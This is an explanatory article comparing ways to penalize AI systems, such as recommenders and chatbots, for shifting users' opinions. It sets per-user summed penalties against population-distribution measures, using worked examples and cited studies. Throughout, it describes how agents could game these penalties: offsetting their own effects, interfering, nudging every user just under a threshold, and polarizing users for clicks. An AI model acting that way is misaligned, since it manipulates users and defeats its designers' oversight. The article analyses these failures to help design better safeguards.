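# Penalizing opinion change caused by AI systems: adding up changes in individual users or comparing the whole population before and after

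## What is being penalized, and what are the two ways of adding it up?

An AI system that talks with many people, or chooses what they read, can change their opinions as a side effect of its main task. A recommender system, the software that picks which posts or videos each user gets, is usually built to keep people clicking, and a chatbot is built to answer questions. If either one changes its users' views on gun control, nobody asked for that change, and the system's goal neither rewards nor penalizes it. One proposed remedy is for the designer to subtract a penalty from the system's score during training when opinions change.

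Training uses a single number, so the designer has to combine the opinion changes of many users into one total. One way is to penalize each person's change and add up the penalties. The other is to compare the distribution of opinion across the population (how many people hold each view) with a baseline distribution, without tracking how each individual changed. For some ordinary patterns of change, the two methods give very different totals, and the choice between them then determines which patterns training discourages.

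### Side-effect penalties

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries out actions and training strengthens whatever earns reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that must get from one place to another as fast as it can, with a vase standing on the shortest path. If the reward counts only speed, the agent walks through the vase. A designer could forbid broken vases, but would then have to think of everything else in the room. Krakovna and colleagues instead charge the agent for disturbance in general:

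$$\text{total reward} = \text{task reward} - \beta \times \text{deviation from a baseline}$$

Here β is a weight the designer sets, and the baseline is whatever state counts as "undisturbed". The subtracted term is a side-effect penalty.

Irreversible change is penalized rather than banned because some tasks require it. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, and an absolute rule against irreversible change would stop it however valuable the omelette was. With a penalty, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the broken eggs, while the second or two saved on the short path does not outweigh the broken vase. The outcome depends heavily on β, which sets the balance between task reward and penalty, because a general deviation measure has no separate category for intended breakages.

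It also means that a penalty usually reduces usefulness. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) measured this in agents built on large language models, which grant each other favors that sometimes harm an absent team. A penalty on harmful favors cut the harm rate among "trap" favors from 43.9% to 24.1%. Some of the added safety came from agents doing less for each other, since the share of favors granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. The success rate of the agents that had asked for help fell by the same seven percentage points.

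Opinions can take the place of the vase if AI systems change them, and at least one large experiment on a real platform found that they can. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of their views on policy and current political news by 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. There was no detectable change in partisanship or in affective polarization (the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and the other one). The experiment cannot show whether anyone at X wanted the shift in views, but a penalty on the change itself would apply either way.

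Systems that write text raise a slightly different worry. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) ask what happens if one "Improve my post" button nudges millions of users in the same direction. Each edit is small enough for the user to accept without much thought. Small changes in the same direction across many people are *aligned nudges*, the pattern that people most often fear a penalty will miss.

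To penalize a change of opinion, one has to write the opinion as a number that stands for one person's position on one question. Tsirtsis and colleagues use a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor); the worked examples below use 0 to 100. This assumes a lot, because a step from 49 to 50 counts the same as a step from 98 to 99, although a person might reasonably feel that only the first involved changing sides.

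### Change compared with what?

Krakovna and colleagues separate the choice of baseline from the choice of deviation measure, and they trace two kinds of bad behavior to the baseline alone.

The obvious baseline for the penalty is the starting state, meaning what each person thought on the day the system went live, but this also penalizes changes of opinion that would have happened without the system. In a test environment built by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalized for departures from the starting state takes the dish off the belt, even though this does nothing for its own task. They call this *interference*. The equivalent for opinions would be a recommender that hides a major news story because it would change users' opinions.

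The other candidate is the state that would have come about without the system. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a baseline of this type for AI agents in general. It starts from the world as it stands when the agent becomes available and considers what would happen if nobody deployed the agent but human activity continued. Applied to opinions, this baseline includes users reading, arguing with relatives and changing their minds, so the penalty covers only the difference the system makes. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, the users left on the chronological feed roughly represent this baseline, although they were still on X.

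Using what would have happened without the system as the baseline has its own problem, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with a vase on a conveyor belt. An agent is rewarded for taking the vase off the belt before it reaches the end and breaks. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, the intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the agent keeps being penalized for it. The agent therefore scores best by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Similarly, suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain the evidence on some question, and the explanation moves the user's opinion from 40 to 55. If the penalty continues for as long as the opinion stays at 55, the chatbot scores best by giving the explanation, collecting a good rating, and then talking the user back down to 40.

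Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. In their example, the agent undoes its own effect over time. With many users, a system can also offset across people, moving some of them to cancel the shift it caused in others, so that a population total stays near its baseline. To prevent offsetting over time, Krakovna and colleagues compare each moment with what would have happened had the agent done nothing at its latest step, so that each change is penalized only once. The designer then has to project both the action and the inaction branches forward to catch delayed effects.

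Work on opinions and preferences has used both main baselines, sometimes together. In *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) penalize a recommender for deviation both from the equilibrium that opinions would reach without its control and from users' current opinions. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) also combine two baselines: users' initial preferences and the preferences they would develop under a recommender that picks at random.

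The two notions are easy to confuse in ordinary speech. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) defines drift as a gradual and often unnoticed move away from a baseline condition, toward a state that would not typically come about by itself. The first part of that definition could describe a comparison with the start, but the last part requires a comparison with a world in which the interaction never happened. In the worked examples below, nobody would have moved without the system, so both baselines give the same answer.

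### A cost for each person, then a total

Let $b_i$ be person $i$'s baseline opinion and $x_i$ the same person's opinion now. The *per-user change* is the difference, $d_i = x_i - b_i$. The *summed per-user penalty* puts each change through a cost function $c$ and averages the results over all $n$ users:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(d_i)$$

Adding without dividing by $n$ gives the same penalty on a larger scale, and a smaller β makes up for it.

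The shape of $c$ determines how heavily large changes are penalized relative to small ones. The simplest choice is the absolute change, $c(d)=|d|$, which penalizes a 20-point move twenty times as much as a 1-point move. Squaring the change, $c(d)=d^2$, makes the penalty four hundred times as large. A designer who considers tiny changes harmless or mostly noise can penalize only the part of a change beyond some threshold $\tau$, using $c(d)=\max(|d|-\tau,\,0)$. With a threshold of 5 points, a 20-point move gets a penalty of 15 and a 1-point move gets none.

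*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) uses the absolute version in a related problem. It models a user who wants to enjoy recommended content without ending up with different views. The user's utility is a weighted benefit from the content minus a weighted absolute distance between their final and initial opinions. This penalty is part of the user's own utility rather than a platform's objective, but the calculation is the same. The model also includes a threshold in its rule for user behavior. A cautious user who finds that their opinion has drifted from its starting point by some tolerance $\delta$ or more becomes less likely to click on the next recommendation.

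All of these shapes penalize movement up and movement down equally. Krakovna and colleagues describe a family of deviation measures that sum differences in value between the current state and the baseline, and the designer of such a measure can count every difference or only the losses. Counting only losses makes sense when the designer knows which direction is worse, as with broken vases. People don't agree on which direction is worse on a contested political question, so the penalties considered here apply to change in either direction.

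Krakovna and colleagues also point out that one older measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so it penalizes breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred. A fixed penalty for each person whose opinion moved at all would have a similar defect, because it would penalize a one-point shift as much as an outright conversion.

### A cost for the population as a whole

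If the designer added up the signed changes instead of their absolute values, one person's move from 40 to 60 would cancel another's move from 60 to 40. Dividing that sum by $n$ would give the shift in the population's average opinion. The plain per-user sum avoids this cancelling by taking the absolute value of each change before averaging.

The shift in the mean is the simplest *population penalty*, a penalty that depends only on the distribution of opinions and not on who holds them. One could compute it from two anonymous lists of numbers, one recording opinions before the change and the other recording them after.

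Opinions in a population can move further apart without changing the average, as when one half shifts down and the other shifts up. To discourage this, a designer can penalize changes in the variance, which is the average squared distance of people's opinions from the mean. The penalty is the difference between the current variance and the baseline variance. It can apply to any change or only to an increase, depending on whether the designer also objects to people becoming more alike.

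Very different distributions can have the same mean and variance, so a designer who wants to compare whole distributions needs a measure of the distance between them. A common one is the *Wasserstein distance*, or W1. The baseline population is like a heap of sand spread along the scale from 0 to 100, with one grain per person, and the present population is like a second heap with the same number of grains. There are many ways to move the grains of the first heap to form the second. W1 is the average distance moved per grain, in points, when the total movement is as small as possible.

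In symbols, with $\mu$ the baseline distribution and $\nu$ the present one,

$$W_1(\mu,\nu)=\min_{\gamma}\int |x-y|\,d\gamma(x,y)$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all the plans for moving $\mu$ onto $\nu$. Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, use this distance next to the average absolute change per user in a simulated recommender.

For opinions on a single line nobody has to search for the cheapest plan. Sort the baseline opinions from lowest to highest, sort the present opinions in the same way, pair the lowest with the lowest and so on up, and average the gaps. Writing $b_{(k)}$ and $x_{(k)}$ for the $k$-th lowest opinion in each list,

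$$W_1=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left|x_{(k)}-b_{(k)}\right|$$

This is the formula for the average absolute change, except that W1 compares whoever is now in 300th place with whoever was in 300th place before, instead of comparing each person with their own earlier self.

### Four ways to move the same amount

Suppose 1,000 people hold opinions on some question, 500 of them at 40 and 500 at 60. The mean is 50 and the variance is 100, since everyone is 10 points from the mean. A system then changes their opinions in one of four ways.

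- **Case A.** Everyone moves up by 1 point, to 41 or 61. These are aligned nudges.
- **Case B.** Fifty people move from 40 to 60, and nobody else moves.
- **Case C.** Twenty-five people at 40 and twenty-five people at 60 exchange positions. This is a *swap*: individuals change while the distribution does not.
- **Case D.** The lower half moves down to 39 and the upper half moves up to 61. This is *mean-preserving polarization*.

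| Measure | A: all up 1 | B: 50 move over | C: 25 pairs swap | D: halves move apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average squared change | 1 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Average change beyond 5 points | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Shift of the mean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance (100 at baseline) | 100 | 99 | 100 | 121 |
| W1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In case B, fifty of the 1,000 people each move 20 points, so the average movement is 50 × 20 / 1,000 = 1 point. The average squared movement is 50 × 20² / 1,000 = 20. W1 is the average gap between the sorted list of opinions before and the sorted list after, compared place by place. In case B, the 451st to 500th places change from 40 to 60 and the rest stay the same, so W1 is also 1. In case C, the two sorted lists are identical, so W1 is 0 even though fifty people have crossed from one side to the other.

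The first row is the same for every case because each was built to contain exactly 1,000 points of movement. A penalty on the average absolute change therefore penalizes all four equally. A designer might well want to treat them differently. If everyone above 50 votes yes, the baseline population is tied. Case A leaves the tie in place, and case B turns it into a win by 550 votes to 450. Case C also ends in a tie, but fifty people have switched their votes. Case D changes no votes but moves the two camps further apart.

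Each population measure stays at its baseline value in at least one case where people's opinions have changed. The mean is the same after the swap and after polarization (D). The variance is the same after the aligned nudges (A) and after the swap, and it falls slightly after conversion (B), so a penalty only on rising variance would be zero in all three cases. W1 does best of the three measures because it is zero only for the swap, but it has the same value for nudging, conversion and polarization, so it cannot distinguish nudging from the other two.

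Three of the rows always fall in the same order. The shift of the mean is never larger than W1, which is never larger than the average absolute change. This second limit holds because W1 is the smallest average movement that could produce the population's before-and-after change, and users' actual movement is one way to produce it. So at equal weight, a W1 penalty is never larger than the plain per-user sum, and it is smaller whenever users' moves partly cancel in the population distribution.

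The objection that adding up individual changes misses small nudges holds only under certain conditions, which still have to be stated. One is evidently the shape of the penalty function. In the first row, moving a thousand people by one point (case A) receives the same penalty as moving fifty people by twenty points (case B). In the next two rows, case A's penalty is a twentieth of case B's under squaring and zero under a 5-point threshold.

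## What does a sum over users let through?

A penalty summed over users treats a thousand one-point changes the same as fifty twenty-point changes only if it uses the absolute value of each change and is applied to people's true opinions. In practice, designers use thresholds or squares and work from noisy measurements, and each of these lets through small changes that move many users in the same direction. Even the absolute value does little to protect a small number of people whose opinions the system can change a lot for a net gain.

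### A per-user penalty in a simulated recommender

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues made an early attempt to train a recommender with such a penalty. They penalized changes in users' preferences, meaning the kinds of content each user values, rather than changes in their positions on a question. The two are similar enough for a useful comparison, and the researchers also consider what would follow if the preferences lay on a political axis.

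Nobody can observe a preference directly, so the first step is to estimate it. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on histories of what a recommender offered each user and what the user picked. From a history, the network produces a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. A fixed formula, the choice model, converts those preferences into predicted choices from the next list of items, and training adjusts the network until the predictions match the recorded choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, Carroll and colleagues have the recommender pick a list, draw a simulated choice from the predictions, add both to the history and repeat. The designer has to assume the choice model, which they concede will be hard to get right in practice.

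They then penalize departures from "safe shifts", which are changes they trust not to be especially harmful. The safe shifts are the two baselines mentioned earlier: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would develop under random recommendations. The list is deliberately short, so the penalty also falls on some harmless changes.

A departure from a safe shift needs a measure of distance. In the model, a user's preferences at time $t$ are a vector $u_t$ and the chosen item is a vector $x_t$. The engagement is their product $x_t^\top u_t$, which is largest when the two point the same way. The distance is

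$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

This is the engagement the user actually gets from the chosen items, minus the engagement the same items would have given a user with the safe preferences. The penalized objective is total engagement minus $\nu_1$ times the distance from the initial preferences and $\nu_2$ times the distance from the preferences under random recommendations. Substituting the formula for $D$ and collecting terms leaves a weighted sum of three engagements:

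$$(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,x_t^\top u_t+\nu_1\,x_t^\top u_0+\nu_2\,x_t^\top u_t^{\text{random}}$$

Carroll and colleagues gave the three equal weight, which means $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are each one third. A recommender trained this way scores well by choosing items that suit the user now, would have suited the user at the start, and would suit the person the user might have become without the recommender.

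They tested the method on simulated users, whose preferences are directions on a circle. Users start near 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°. Users whose preferences are near 80° choose somewhat predictably, and those near 270° choose very predictably. Predictable users generate more engagement, so a recommender trained for long-run engagement gains by moving users toward 270°. Without the penalty, the recommender did move them that way. Under random recommendations, users drifted toward 80°.

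The results below are averages over 1,000 simulated trajectories. They come from "oracle" training, in which the recommender learned from the simulated users themselves rather than from the network's imitation of them.

| Engagement with the chosen items | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Under the user's current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Under the initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
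| Under the preferences random recommendations would produce | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum of the three | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced ordinary engagement by about 30 percent, but the recommender stopped serving items that the users' earlier selves would have found worthless. The sum includes ordinary engagement, and higher is better. When Carroll and colleagues trained on the network's simulated users instead, the true sums were 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it, so the penalized recommender still scored higher. However, the network overestimated the sum for one unpenalized recommender, giving 8.91 when the true sum was 6.33.

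The distance in this experiment is a signed difference, unlike the absolute or squared costs defined earlier. Subtracting the table's second row from its first gives a distance from the initial preferences of 7.57 without the penalty and −0.93 with it. A negative value means that the chosen items suited the users' initial preferences better than their current ones. In an average over users, one person's negative value can cancel another's positive value. The measure can also miss a change within one person. If the chosen item lies at 100° and a user's preference moves from 70° to 130°, the item is 30° away both before and after. The engagement is then the same and the distance is zero, although the preference has turned by 60°.

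The simulated users all began near one preference, which limits what the simulation can show about adding up individual changes. No two groups could swap preferences, and no two camps could move apart. Without a penalty, the recommender produced one large shift in a common direction, which almost any per-user or population measure would detect. The experiment is evidence that a per-user penalty can prevent that kind of shift, but it didn't test small nudges, swaps or movements in opposite directions.

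The experiment is also small by current standards. Each recommender took less than half an hour to train on a laptop. Later designs have kept the general idea, including Mariano and Frasca's 2026 recommender, which applies it to opinions on a social network.

### A threshold gives every user a free allowance

The simplest way for nudges in the same direction to go unpenalized is for the penalty to have a threshold. With the 5-point threshold used earlier, the penalty is zero in case A, where everyone moved up by 1 point.

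The penalty stays zero if everyone moves by 5 points, but in a realistic population a shift of that size can decide a vote. Suppose 1,000 people hold opinions spread evenly from 0 to 100, and everyone above 50 votes yes, so the vote is tied. A system then moves everyone up by 5 points, except the few near the top of the scale who have less room. About fifty people cross the midpoint, and yes wins by roughly 550 to 450. The vote came out the same in case B, where fifty people moved 20 points each and the same threshold gave a penalty of 0.75. Here the penalty is zero, even though the total movement is about five times as large.

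Training also favors using the whole allowance. If each point of movement raises the system's score, and the penalty beyond the 5-point threshold outweighs that gain, the best-scoring change is exactly 5 points for every user.

The choice of baseline can make this worse. If the designer compares each user's opinions with those held at the start, the allowance is 5 points in total. If the comparison is instead with the previous week, similar to the stepwise comparison that Krakovna and colleagues use against offsetting, the allowance renews every week, and ten weeks of unpenalized nudges can add up to 50 points. A designer who wants both a threshold and a stepwise baseline needs a separate record of the accumulated change.

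### Squaring makes it cheapest to move everyone a little

Squared costs are attractive because they penalize large changes in one person heavily. They also make spreading a change the cheapest way to achieve it. Suppose a system needs 1,000 points of movement in one direction and divides it equally among $k$ people. Each moves $1000/k$ points, so the total squared cost is

$$k\left(\frac{1000}{k}\right)^2=\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{k}$$

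The penalty is 20,000 if the shift is spread over fifty people and 1,000 if it is spread over a thousand. For any fixed shift in the average opinion, moving everyone equally gives the lowest penalty.

That comparison takes the total movement as given. The more important matter is whether the penalty can reduce the movement to zero. Let $g$ be the task reward the system earns for each point by which it moves one user, and let $L$ be the weight on that user's penalty. A nudge of $d$ points then adds

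$$gd-Ld^2$$

to the system's score. The slope of this expression is $g-2Ld$, which is zero at

$$d=\frac{g}{2L}$$

This is the best nudge for every user with the same $g$, and it is above zero for any finite weight because the penalty on the first small movement is almost zero. If $g$ is 1 and $L$ is 0.5, the best nudge is 1 point, which is case A. At those values, a nudge of a tenth of a point brings a gain of 0.1 and a penalty of only 0.005. Raising $L$ tenfold cuts the best nudge to a tenth of a point.

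With an absolute cost, the score for an upward nudge $d$ is $gd-Ld$, or $(g-L)d$. If $L$ is larger than $g$, any movement lowers the score, so the best nudge is zero. If $L$ is smaller than $g$, each further point of movement raises the score, and the system pushes the user as far as it can. Real gains probably shrink as the push gets larger, so the system might stop short of that limit. The best nudge would still be zero if $L$ exceeded the gain per point from the first bit of movement.

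The objection that per-user sums miss aligned nudges therefore applies only to cost functions that are flat at zero, such as squares and thresholds. A designer who wants extra protection against large changes can keep the corner at zero by adding the absolute and squared costs, $L_1|d|+L_2d^2$. The best nudge is then zero when $g$ is at most $L_1$, and $(g-L_1)/(2L_2)$ when $g$ is larger.

All of this can happen even if the system wasn't built to persuade. The gain $g$ might come from users becoming more predictable, as in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, or it might be the engagement that a recommender would lose by avoiding some persuasive but popular posts. The designer rarely knows $g$ in advance, and it can differ across questions and users. Setting $L$ very high would guard against nudges, but it would also discourage the system from giving good answers that change someone's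 mind.

### Noise hides a small shift in the average of absolute changes

The argument for the absolute cost assumed that the designer knows each person's true change. Suppose instead that each measured change includes a random error that is independent across people and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Suppose also that the system has moved all 1,000 users up by exactly 1 point.

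If the designer averages the measured changes with their signs, the errors mostly cancel. The standard error of the average, which is the typical size of the error that remains, is

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{1000}}\approx 0.316$$

The 1-point shift is therefore about 3.2 standard errors, enough to stand out clearly from chance.

Taking absolute values first prevents that cancelling. Even if nobody's opinion has changed, the average absolute reading is $10\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 7.98 points, all of it error. With a true shift of $\mu$ points, the expected reading is

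$$10\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,e^{-\mu^2/200}+\mu\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{10}\right)-1\right]$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For $\mu=1$ the two terms are 7.94 and 0.08, which add up to 8.02. The shift of a full point has raised the average by 0.04.

The rise is so small because the shift increases the counted change for some people and reduces it for others, and these effects almost cancel. Someone whose error was +7 now shows a change of 8, and someone whose error was −7 now shows a change of −6, which counts as 6.

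Individual people's absolute readings have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100-7.98^2}$, or about 6.03. For 1,000 people, the standard error of the average is 0.19, so a rise of 0.04 is about 0.2 standard errors, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

To find how many people each method needs, set the expected signal equal to three standard errors. For the signed average,

$$\frac{3\times 10}{\sqrt n}=1,\qquad n=900$$

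For the average absolute change,

$$\frac{3\times 6.03}{\sqrt n}=0.0399,\qquad n\approx 206{,}000$$

Squaring the readings does little better. The average rises from 100 to 101, but the individual values have a standard deviation of about 141, so it takes about 180,000 people for the rise to equal three standard errors. The gap widens for smaller shifts. Detecting a half-point shift takes 3,600 people with the signed average and about 3.3 million with the average absolute change.

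These numbers might not be a problem for a platform with hundreds of millions of users, provided that it can measure opinions on that scale. But a platform of any size faces a second difficulty, because the designer has to know that the reading would have been 7.98 without any shift. An error of half a percent in the assumed noise level moves that figure by 0.04, as much as the shift itself. A designer who slightly underestimated the noise would therefore find a nudge where there was none, and would miss a real one after overestimating it.

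Noise does more than make detection hard. If training uses the noisy readings to compute the penalty, it also removes the corner that made the absolute cost effective. Near zero, a small nudge increases some absolute readings and decreases almost as many others, so the expected penalty is flat there, just as it is with squares. The best nudge now satisfies

$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{10}\right)-1=\frac{g}{L}$$

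If measurements were exact, a penalty weight of twice the gain would stop all nudging. With 10 points of measurement noise and the same weight, the system does best by nudging every user about 6.7 points. Limiting that nudge to 1 point requires a weight more than twelve times the gain. A designer could instead compute the penalty from a predictive model of users, as Carroll and colleagues did. This avoids survey noise, but the model's errors then affect the penalty.

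### A sum can trade a few people for everyone else

Suppose a service has a million users and moves a hundred of them by 50 points each. Their combined movement is 5,000 points, so the average absolute change rises by 0.005 points. A penalty on that average is the same whether the service nearly converts a hundred people or nudges everybody by 0.005 points. Any improvement elsewhere in the service outweighs this penalty if its value is even slightly larger.

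Squaring the changes gives more weight to concentrated movement. The hundred people now add 0.25 to the average squared change, while the same total movement spread over a million users adds 0.000025. But which users the system moves depends on how $g$ varies among them. Suppose the system gains 0.8 per point from most users and 1.5 per point from a hundred who are unusually easy to influence or unusually profitable. Under an absolute penalty with $L=1$, the system leaves the majority alone but pushes the hundred to the end of the scale. Under a squared penalty with $L=0.5$, it moves the hundred by only 1.5 points each, but also moves everyone else by 0.8.

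Research on how an agent should weigh its effects on several others has tried alternatives to a plain sum. In *Be Considerate* (2022), Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues train an agent in an environment that others will use afterwards. The agent receives its own task reward, plus an extra reward at the end that depends on how well the others can then do. The paper compares three versions of the extra reward. The first uses the others' expected return, which is an average over them when the probabilities are equal. The second uses only the return of whoever would do worst. The third counts losses relative to the starting state and ignores improvements.

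The choice of rule changes what an agent does in a small experiment by Alamdari and colleagues. Six agents enter a grid from different points to play with a doll, and the first must decide where to leave it. When rewarded for the average return, it leaves the doll as close as possible to most of the other agents. Under the worst-case rule, it leaves the doll where the farthest agent has the shortest walk. Under the losses-only rule, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for agent 6.

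The worst-case rule, applied to opinions, would penalize the largest change in any one user, $\max_i |d_i|$. The penalty is 1 in case A, 20 in case B, 20 in the swap and 1 when the two halves move apart. This rule protects the hundred people whom the sum did not protect. For aligned nudges it is worse than the sum, because once one user has moved by 20 points, the system can move all the others by up to 20 points without increasing the penalty. It is also very sensitive to noise. With errors of 10 points, the largest of 1,000 absolute readings would typically be about 34 points even if no opinion had changed.

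A designer can also use a weighted sum, giving more weight to the people they particularly want to protect. In an example from Alamdari and colleagues, the shortest path to an exit crosses a garden, and the garden's owner loses 20 points of reward whenever someone walks through it. An agent that gives the owner no weight walks through the garden. At a weight of 1, it goes around. At a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, because it counts each later trespass as a loss of 200 points. The fence then forces another agent to take the longer path too. Giving one person more weight can therefore leave others worse off, and someone has to choose the weights.

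*Be Considerate* (2021), a preprint by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, combines the two in a formula that multiplies each agent's expected return by that agent's weight and takes the smallest result. It also notes that under the losses-only rule, an agent may still do harm if it does just enough good to make up for it. All these versions require the returns of different agents to be comparable, but Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that agents may gain rewards on very different scales. A common 0-to-100 scale for opinions makes the numbers look comparable, but 10 points may not mean the same to a committed campaigner as to someone who has barely thought about the question.

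The same research group later extended the approach to beliefs in *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023), which considers how an AI system might change what people know or believe because nobody told it not to. The robot in the paper shares a kitchen with one human and gets an extra reward that depends on how well the human will do afterwards, given what the human has seen. In one experiment, a sign warns that the floor is wet. Knocking over the sign would save the robot two steps, but the human would then think the floor was dry, slip and lose 10 points, so the robot goes around the sign. In another, an open cupboard would reveal expired food. The human would correctly believe that there was food there, eat it and get sick, so the robot closes the door.

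This method penalizes the consequences of a belief rather than the change itself. Unlike the penalties considered so far, it therefore doesn't penalize a robot for correcting a dangerous mistake. For political opinions, this would be a weakness. Someone who moves from 49 to 50 on gun control will usually be no better or worse off personally, so a rule based on that person's own outcomes would give aligned nudges almost no penalty. Klassen and colleagues do not offer a way to add up effects over many people. They list the realistic case, with many humans whose objectives may conflict, as an open problem.

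### Performative power, an average of per-user distances

Outside the work on side effects, economists and computer scientists studying digital markets have proposed a measure that closely resembles the average absolute change. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, want to quantify how far a firm can steer the people who use its platform. For $n$ participants and a set $A$ of actions that the firm could take, such as deploying one ranking algorithm or another, their definition amounts to

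$$P=\sup_{a\in A}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[\text{dist}(z_i,\,z_i^{a})\right]$$

Here $z_i$ is some fact about participant $i$ under current conditions, and $z_i^{a}$ is its value if the firm took action $a$. In one of the paper's examples, $z_i$ is the time a viewer spends on a certain genre of video, and the distance is the absolute difference in minutes. If $z$ is an opinion, the expression after the supremum is the average absolute change in opinion, measured from what people would have thought without the action.

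The supremum makes this a measure of capacity, because it picks out the action with the largest effect, whether or not the firm ever takes it. A platform with high performative power may therefore have changed very little so far. A penalty in training would instead use the same average for the system being trained. An outside investigator can get a lower limit on $P$ by measuring the effect of any single action. Noise is a problem here too, because if a viewer's watch time varies at random and independently in the two situations, the expected absolute difference is above zero even for an action that has no effect.

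A firm that wants accurate predictions can fit its model to people as they are, or it can steer them toward behavior that is easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues also show that, under a regularity condition on the prediction errors, performative power sets an upper limit on how much the firm can gain by steering. A platform that can move people only slightly on average therefore has little predictive accuracy to gain from steering them. The result does not limit what a slight shift in everyone might do to a close vote.

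Related theory measures change in the population as a whole. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, defines a population's sensitivity to a predictive model in terms of the W1 distance between the distributions that two different models would produce. Unlike performative power, this measure stays at zero when viewers only swap habits with one another.

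## What does a penalty on the population distribution let through?

The mean and W1 both detect nudges that push users in the same direction, and the mean is easier to estimate from noisy data than a sum of absolute changes. But they share two weaknesses with per-user sums. If the penalty is squared, the system still gains more from small nudges than the penalty takes away, and large changes in a few people still add little to the penalty.

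Population penalties also have gaps of their own, which shrink as the designer compares more of the distribution.

### The mean alone

A penalty on the mean is zero whenever the total upward movement equals the total downward movement. Case D, where the two halves each move a point outward, is a mild example. The system could also push the lower half to 0 and the upper half to 100. Everyone would move 40 points, but the mean would still be 50.

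A system can have a reason to do this even if it has no interest in politics. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, model a news aggregator that splits neutral users into two camps because this brings in more clicks. Each user has an opinion between −1 and 1, and each article argues for one side, −1 or +1. After every article, the opinion changes according to

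$$x_{t+1}=\alpha x_0+\beta x_t+(1-\alpha-\beta)\,u_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the user's opinion at step $t$, $x_0$ is their initial opinion and $u_t$ is the article's position. The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly the initial opinion keeps pulling the user back, $\beta$ is the weight of the current opinion, and the article gets the rest. If the recommendations stay at one position $u$, the opinion settles where a further step no longer changes it:

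$$x_\infty=kx_0+(1-k)u,\qquad k=\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}$$

A share $k$ of the final opinion comes from the user's starting point, and the remaining $1-k$ comes from the recommender.

Users are more likely to click on articles they agree with. The aggregator mostly shows the side that has earned the higher proportion of clicks so far, and shows the other side with a small probability $\epsilon$. A neutral user clicks on both sides equally often at first, but a few chance clicks tip the aggregator toward one of them. Its articles then move the user that way, which makes further clicks on that side more likely. In the long run the opinion of such a user averages

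$$\pm(1-k)(1-2\epsilon)$$

With one set of values that Rossi and colleagues simulate ($\alpha=0.2$, $\beta=0.7$, $\epsilon=0.05$), users who start neutral move to ±0.3, or 35 and 65 on the 0-to-100 scale. Their simulations suggest that these users are equally likely to go either way, so a large population that began at 50 would keep a mean of about 50, and a penalty on change in the mean would be close to zero. The formula for clicks gives a rate of 0.635, compared with 0.5 when the aggregator picks sides at random, so the aggregator gets 27 percent more clicks by moving people about 15 points each.

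Rossi and colleagues also find that more randomness reduces the effect. If $\epsilon$ were 0.25, the two groups would settle near 42 and 58 and the click rate would fall to 0.54. A penalty on the mean provides no incentive to accept a lower click rate in exchange for a smaller effect.

### The mean and the variance

Penalizing changes in the variance as well would detect this split, since the variance rises from 0 to at least 225. But many distributions share the same mean and variance. Take the familiar population with 500 people at 40 and 500 at 60, which has a mean of 50 and a variance of 100. Suppose a system leaves 800 people at 55 and 200 at 30. The new mean is

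$$0.8\times 55+0.2\times 30=50$$

and the new variance is

$$0.8\times 5^2+0.2\times 20^2=100$$

Neither number has changed, so the penalty is zero. But if everyone above 50 votes yes, a tie has become an 800 to 200 win. W1 is 9 points, so people must have moved by at least 9 points on average.

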